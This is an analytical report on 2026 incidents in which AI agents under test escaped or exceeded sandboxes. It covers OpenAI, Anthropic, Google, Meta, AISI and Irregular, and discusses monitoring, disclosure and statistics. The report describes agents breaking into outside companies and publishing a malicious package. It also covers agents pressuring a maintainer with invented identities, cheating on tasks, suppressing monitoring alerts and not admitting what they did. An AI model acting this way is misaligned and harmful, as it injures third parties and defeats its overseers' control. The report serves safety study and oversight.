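Other evidence suggests that ordinary sandboxes can no longer contain models of this kind. The agents exploited flaws in the package server that its maker did not know about, so keeping the software up to date would not have prevented the escape. When responders closed one route, the agents soon found another. They also broke into the production systems of a company that had nothing to do with OpenAI's configuration. SandboxEscapeBench uses known weaknesses, so it could not have measured these abilities.

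The incident does not show that every sandbox would have failed. OpenAI's network rules blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then went through the package server. Nobody knows whether the same agents could have escaped from an environment without a package server. They also had far more time and computing power, and far more agents running alongside them, than a model in a typical escape test.

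Poor decisions best explain why the agents had a second chance. The repair itself was competent, and it most likely failed so quickly because of the models' ability. Responders fixed the faults they had found, as they might have done after a human attack, and restarted the tests. This is no longer safe when thousands of agents can look for the next fault. A sandbox for such agents has to stay closed even if one of its supporting services fails.

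OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This combination is hard to call rare, because all three had occurred together by May, when an agent that could not find a file asked other agents for it through the server. A developer that runs enough agents should expect the combination to recur.

### OpenAI's planned changes

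By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, and it then required all work in the affected environment to run in small virtual machines. By 23 July, it had locked down the research model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. The longer plan in the August report covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response, and much of it was still in progress at the time.

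For containment, OpenAI is putting high-risk agents in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. These agents are not allowed internet access, even indirectly through another service, although some can use a store of cached web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents still need, and using its own models to search for weaknesses. These changes address the route the agents took in July, because a break-in at one service should no longer give access to the whole environment. They also follow the earlier advice of Babcock and colleagues to combine different kinds of barriers.

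The monitoring plan depends on software that reads agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning and, as METR found, showed little interest in hiding it there. But OpenAI made this judgement after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The monitor would also need to work on models that are less open about their plans.

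The alert on 27 June showed that an earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. The more important change is to how staff respond. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the work if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop runs automatically when nobody responds.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of one of the machines the package server ran on. Under the new rule, staff should have paused the tests by about 13:00, before the agents reached those secrets at 14:43.

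OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently during training and to intervene in a run when problems become serious enough. It will also test models that it uses only internally, including models like the one behind most of the attack. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its product harness and standing instructions reduced attacks on forbidden infrastructure more than 100-fold. Evaluators may be able to keep such instructions when they remove the classifiers, but they would need to check that the instructions did not also lower the model's measured ability.

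The plan does not include a way to find and remove impossible tasks, even though OpenAI considers them a significant cause of the incident. Doing this well would be difficult because some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible. The first model to solve one would show a new level of skill, so discarding them all would make the benchmark less useful.

A simpler measure would be to let agents report that a task seems impossible and give them credit if they are right. Agents could also have a channel for reporting misconduct. METR found that few agents considered raising an alarm, and that some of those few saw no way to contact anyone. OpenAI's plan does not mention adding such a channel.

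## What labs found when they searched their old test runs

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, to check whether its models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed. A retrospective review like this can cover far more runs than a staged escape test, so it is more likely to find rare events. It can also find failures that no evaluator thought to test for. But it is limited to what the company recorded, chose to search and recognised as a problem.

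Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It found possible cases on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. A day later it had identified six runs, making up three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

### A false instruction and an open connection

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

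The models therefore had no barrier to break, and the false statement gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the test. These exercises normally use realistic targets, so a convincing website did not by itself show that something had gone wrong. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the network, a claim that the model has no internet access becomes false and may mislead it, but the instruction still applies.

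Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-ins. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed them too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company explains that it watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

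### What the models did when the targets looked real

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and attacked it. The model took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's later assessment reports that the model also deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

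Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated. It spent hundreds of actions trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

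In the remaining incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It too had assumed everything was simulated. Later it noticed that the system belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three cases were not a controlled comparison. By 31 August, it no longer believed that the incidents were only operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have used the models' stated beliefs to make such strong claims about what they actually believed.

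Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of output that the model had received during its run, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly said this. Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from various points. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

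Anthropic used the same method on the encouraging case, restarting the research model near the point where it had stopped attacking. The model continued attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. A model restarted halfway through an attack may just continue what it was doing, and other models simulated the tools and graded many of the results. But the experiments are better evidence about motives than the model's own commentary, which the July account had relied on. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still said that "the model believed" the false statement, although Anthropic had just retreated from that claim.

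Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 could reach a real company, but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic's new simulated exercise cannot be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would do so as often on real systems.

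### One run in 23,500

If every run had Anthropic's average chance of a break-in, about one in 23,500, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 runs would all be clean is

(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

A developer that ran 1,000 tests would therefore have about a 96% chance of finding nothing wrong. By the rule of three, it could then conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

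Checking only a sample of old transcripts has a similar weakness. Anthropic found six bad runs by searching the whole set. A company that read a random tenth of the transcripts would have a 90% chance of missing each bad run and about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six.

The 96% figure depends on the runs being independent, but they weren't. The four attacks by Opus 4.7 were attempts at the same exercise with the same unlucky name, which an average over all the runs doesn't show.

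If a developer runs only one exercise, its result can depend almost entirely on which exercise it picks, even over 1,000 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the 141,006 runs consisted of 141 exercises with about 1,000 runs each. Anthropic says that each incident came from a different exercise, so 138 of the 141 would have had no incident. A developer that picked one exercise at random would have a 98% chance of picking one of those 138. If it instead picked the exercise with the real company's name, and the true break-in rate there was four in 1,000, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one break-in in 1,000 runs.

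The rate also depends on which runs the total includes. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and counted seven bad runs, or one in 69 million. Those transcripts included training, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subsidiary agents, so the lower rate doesn't mean hacking tests are safer than Anthropic had thought. A more useful rate would count only hacking tests with an open connection.

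### The incident the first search missed

The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. They included a run from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The fault in Irregular's environments had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, twice as long as the July account suggested.

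By September, Anthropic had examined this incident less closely than the others, but its preliminary view was that it was no worse. The model tried to abort the test and failed, so one easy precaution may be to give agents a reliable way to end a test they cannot or should not finish.

After this discovery, Anthropic widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity".

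Finding all four was a useful check, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so the search might be more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Anthropic's other work gives reasons to be cautious about reviews by AI models. It found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic says its staff also sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

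The severity threshold also leaves out lesser failures. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox. These near misses may be more useful to an engineer than the four serious incidents, because they show where the next serious incident could start.

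### The same fault at four developers

Irregular had tested other companies' models in the same way. It told OpenAI about a case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. As in Anthropic's tests, the model had been told that there was no internet access.

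A day later, after the news outlet The Information reported the breach, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). The Information also reported that the model had changed something in the hacked company's internal system. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account once it had the facts.

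Google waited much longer to confirm its incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies during an exercise in May. It guessed passwords in one run and used credentials it had found in public in two others. Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

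| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure | What came before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Meta | Irregular told it | 5 August | A report by The Information |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Its own review in August | September | Preparation of transcripts for METR |
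| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September | Questions from *The Wall Street Journal* |

Google argued that the incidents hadn't needed disclosure because Gemini did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws and sets rules for them, and these three companies had invited nobody. Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini had already entered their systems. Anthropic's experiments with its research model also show that a model may stop once without doing so reliably.

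#### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the exercise that used the real company's name. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's sensitive data. Irregular's instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Staff normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website.

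Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real site. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The incidents were hard to spot because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when it is working as intended. Irregular also had little time, since developers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

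Meta called the connection problem a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run the tests, which typically had internet access. If that is right, the network may have been set up as Irregular expected, and the mistake may have been telling the models they were offline. To catch that mistake, someone would have had to compare the network settings with the prompt.

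Irregular describes the cases as "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's account covers the name collision but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He adds that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's post.

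Irregular also gave no total. It had earlier declined to say whether any incidents remained undisclosed, The Record reported. Google had known about three since late July and had not yet disclosed them. In August, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", so a reader would reasonably have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete. Google's name appeared on it about five weeks later.

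The four developers have disclosed at least nine incidents in Irregular's environments: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta. The total is at least twelve if each run is counted separately, because Anthropic treats four attacks on one company as a single incident. With twelve runs, Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 would require more than 120,000 simulations. Irregular may have run that many, but it has not published the number.

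These disclosures all trace back to one contractor, so they are not four independent measurements of how often sandboxes fail. They are more informative about the models, because systems from four competing developers all attacked real organisations under similar conditions. The behaviour therefore does not seem peculiar to one company's training. The attacks required little skill. Irregular says the website in its exercise lacked several common protections and was easy for most advanced models to exploit.

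Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is closed and to confirm that the task can be solved. Testers should also have the model try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision, and use a live monitor to end any run that leaves its permitted scope. Following these rules would probably have exposed the open connection, though the first two work only if someone carries them out properly every time.

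### How complete are the disclosures?

A developer's list of incidents can be incomplete because the developer did not search, missed something when it did, or decided not to publish what it found. Anthropic's search missed its fourth incident, and Google chose not to publish its three. OpenAI's record is harder to assess because new incidents kept emerging after its August report.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a public collection of software for the Ruby programming language. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* dates that attack to May, two months before the one on Hugging Face. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such events, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*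 reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

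According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state about more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents in tests. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 incidents are cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not be as serious. An agent might count as out of control just for contacting a forbidden website. Without a definition of lost control, the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's four incidents, which include only break-ins at real organisations.

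One of the complaint's more serious allegations is that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation about foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, which may refer to the same case. If the date is right, this happened in the same month that agents took over OpenAI's package server, before the company restarted its tests in July.

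The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the 80 cases.

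OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He cited the company's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, and its new framework, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He neither confirms nor disputes the number in the statements quoted by NPR and by Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

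Pusateri has a point about being singled out, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real companies. A high count can also reflect a thorough search, because a developer that never examines its old runs has few incidents to report. But neither point explains why the public has seen fewer cases than OpenAI allegedly described to the state. OpenAI may have judged some too minor to publish, or may still be investigating them. It could resolve much of this by publishing a list that gives each case's date and type of environment, what the agent reached, and who noticed.

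Even a company willing to publish everything can report only what it recorded. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during a test, a later search could find nothing because the evidence was never recorded.

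## Tests run by outsiders on their own infrastructure

An outside organisation that builds its own sandbox keeps its own records, so the model's developer can't decide which incidents become public. But the organisation also has to contain the model, and it can make the same mistakes as a developer. AISI published three studies relevant to both points between July and September 2026. Each examined what models do when a forbidden route is open during a hacking task, so all three are mainly about propensity. None measured how well a sandbox withstands a determined attack.

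### How often models broke the rules

A model that finds the flag by a forbidden shortcut looks more skilled than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, examined how often models tried this in its cybersecurity tests. AISI defined cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow. A model could cheat by this definition without meaning to deceive anyone.

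The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises in simulated environments, with rules about what the model could attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). A separate language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked attempts to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

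All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). With 475 independent runs, each figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the study does not show that Sol tried to cheat less often than GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more.

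These rates measure cheating, not just attempted escape. Some models searched the internet for a solution, while others probed the test software for the answer or attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on. Attacking the host threatens containment, but looking up an answer does not.

AISI says that in its most serious case, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This appears to be the episode in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, in which Sol ran code on an outside service during a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The attempt to get in failed, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. This is some evidence that AISI's boundary was sound, but it comes from a single attack that nobody had planned as a test.

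AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of reasoning because it did not have full access to those models' reasoning.

### 122 runs on the open internet

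On 25 July, four days after publishing that study, AISI began comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they had live internet access to download tools. AISI had also disabled the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

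The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what they could do on the internet. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes another instruction, to "try different methods and tools" if the first approach failed. In some runs, AISI also supplied the wrong task prompt, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

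AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of nine clean runs.

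The runs were also not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left its account details in public with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. A developer that tests only its own models could not have seen this interaction between two companies' agents. AISI adds that a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the count overstates the number of separate incidents.

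In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a supply-chain attack in which the attacker corrupts software that the real target may later install. The agent invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), coincidental matches in names and keywords had led the agent to treat two unconnected developers as targets. Sol's two actions involved opening accounts with outside services and exposing a server containing attack code to the internet, where the code did not work.

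AISI stresses that no sandbox escape took place. It had permitted the internet access, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, so the runs don't show whether the machines would have contained an attempt. The runs are better evidence of propensity than most staged tests, because the internet and the people on it were real. The wrong prompt doesn't explain all of the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with the correct instructions.

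#### Whether Mythos 5 knew the targets were real

In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a follow-up that AISI published on 23 October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to a certain point. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful.

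When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. It often agreed that the attack would do harm and then went ahead. It also wrongly concluded that real people were simulated but never made the opposite error, a pattern AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

The result is less favourable than Anthropic's own findings about the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published in Irregular's test. In Anthropic's experiments, the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The two incidents differed, and a sentence in a summary may influence a model less than evidence it has just seen. Still, a developer that relied only on those experiments could have expected that clear evidence would stop the model.

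Anthropic published a separate analysis of the AISI incident on the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from a chosen point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays began partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so the 83% is not the chance of an attack in a fresh run. The comparison between models is more useful, and suggests that something specific to Mythos 5 contributed to the incident.

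Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI's test ran without Anthropic's safeguards, so it cannot confirm this. Anthropic had already found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the malicious package.

### What AISI had misjudged

AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. A careful human maintainer, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the most serious attempt.

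AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had good reasons to do so. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures. The cheating study had described a model using an outside service to attack AISI. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so AISI knew what agents without classifiers could do once they reached the internet.

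AISI had used advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, in an exercise it described on 7 July. That kind of search probably would not have prevented the incident, because the internet access was deliberate rather than a misconfiguration.

The incident repeated the combination of events that OpenAI called rare, at a different organisation and within about two weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote "It happened again" when introducing AISI's report.

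AISI handled the aftermath better than most of the developers had. It stopped the runs at the first alert, whereas OpenAI's staff had let theirs continue in June. AISI published a week after the alert, but OpenAI says AISI did not tell the company about Sol's actions until 3 August, the day before publication.

AISI now plans to watch tests live, check that tasks are solvable, and require a justification for any internet access. By August, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. It also intended to have METR review the incident, which is sensible because AISI is in the same position when it investigates its own test as a developer that does so.

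### Astra on a simulated internet

AISI's next study recreated the conditions of the July incident without exposing real people to the agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the simulation had no live systems and that the classifiers were off. Other AI models produced the responses the agent saw, as in the AISI tests that OpenAI's card summarised. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, each run started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the agent had already run out of easy options.

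AISI counted the runs in which a model completed an attack on outside software that nobody had asked for. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission makes a model safer only if a person is there to refuse.

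AISI found Astra worse than Sol at staying within scope, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the launch announcement said Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

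Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI planted bait in clearly forbidden infrastructure, while AISI offered a whole simulated internet and at first was less explicit about what was out of bounds.

AISI's measure also depends on skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a model that tried one and failed would not be counted. Some of the gap between Astra and the older models could therefore reflect capability instead of propensity, and GPT-5.5 may have tried even though it completed no attacks. Counting first attempts as well as completed attacks would separate propensity from capability.

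The 29.2% is also more than double the 12% in OpenAI's card for AISI's runs without a rule about the internet. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test.

AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation, and says only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The study also looked for a failure that AISI had already seen in July. AISI regards finding new kinds of failure as an open problem.

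### Kimi K3 and a disputed sandbox

Outside testers don't always agree on whether a model escaped. In early August, the American security start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) recounts that, without hacking anything, the model reached the internet, downloaded the benchmark's answers from GitHub and read the solution from disk.

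According to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, AISI had developed the test environment, but Frontier Security was running it. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed Frontier's configuration. Each organization stood to benefit from its own explanation.

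AISI's explanation is more convincing. Its July study covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that searching the internet for solutions was a common form of cheating, so the behaviour is not unique to Kimi K3. Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. The model did not need unusual skill either. A joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had found it well behind the leading models at cyber tasks. The episode is therefore evidence that the model was willing to take shortcuts and that the sandbox had a gap, but not that the model could break through a working barrier.

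### What outsiders published first

Outsiders publish some findings that developers have not, but the record is mixed. The July incident is the clearest case. AISI discovered it, investigated it and told OpenAI, and both published accounts on the same day. Anthropic left the incident out of its September review of its models' attacks and promised a separate analysis, which did not appear until October.

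OpenAI's system card described the simulated attacks from AISI's tests of Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its study. Socket complains that the launch announcement, which far more people would read, left them out. AISI's one-sentence summary of its study begins with the finding that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outside testers are therefore useful even when the developer has disclosed the facts, because they can decide which facts to emphasize.

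Outside hosts' containment mistakes also extend beyond July. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never succeeded. This was a capability test in which AISI had told the models to break in. The models' safeguards were off and no security team was defending the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

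A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the perfect scores are not evidence that they could have got in from the planned starting point. AISI had again misjudged what its agents could reach, but this time it had turned off internet access, so the mistake affected a test score rather than third parties. Testers will probably keep making configuration errors, so there is good reason to have a separate barrier that works even if the range is misconfigured.

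### What the developers still controlled

AISI ran its own sandboxes but depended on developers for the models. It tests unreleased and restricted models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI can switch off a developer's classifiers only because the developer trusts it to, and the developer also decides how much of a model's reasoning AISI sees. Frontier Security needed no such agreement to test Kimi K3, because it is an open-weight model that anyone can download.

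After the July incident, OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It also promised to recommend security controls to them for high-risk tests of Astra. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such controls because an accident in AISI's range can give its model access to other people's systems. But the same controls let a company influence how its own model is tested. If Anthropic had refused to let AISI run Mythos 5 with open internet access and no classifiers, the model would not have attacked the open-source project, and AISI might not have learned that the model would do this.

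## Why tests built on a lab's own benchmarks and sandboxes raise questions of independence

AISI ran its July tests on its own machines, but the developers had decided which models it received and whether it could test them without their classifiers. The tests were therefore only partly independent. A fuller description has to include who wrote the tasks, who hosted the sandbox, who set the prompts and the budget, who scored the runs, who decided what to publish, and who paid.

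### Six decisions in six tests

| Test | Tasks | Sandbox | Prompts and budget | Scoring | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | Oxford and AISI | Oxford and AISI | Oxford and AISI | Their program, by exact match of the flag | Oxford and AISI | No developer payment mentioned; AISI is a public body |
| Staged escape by Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; no score given | Anthropic | Anthropic |
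| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026 | Academics, with feedback from three developers | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, apparently without the benchmark's transcript check | OpenAI, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI |
| Irregular's exercises for Anthropic | Irregular | Irregular | Prompt by Anthropic; budget not stated | Not stated | Anthropic first, then Irregular | Anthropic, as a customer |
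| AISI's runs, July 2026 | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI | Public money |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | None; they studied OpenAI's runs | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates in scope | METR and Redwood, largely using an OpenAI model | METR, after redactions by OpenAI | No fee; about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |

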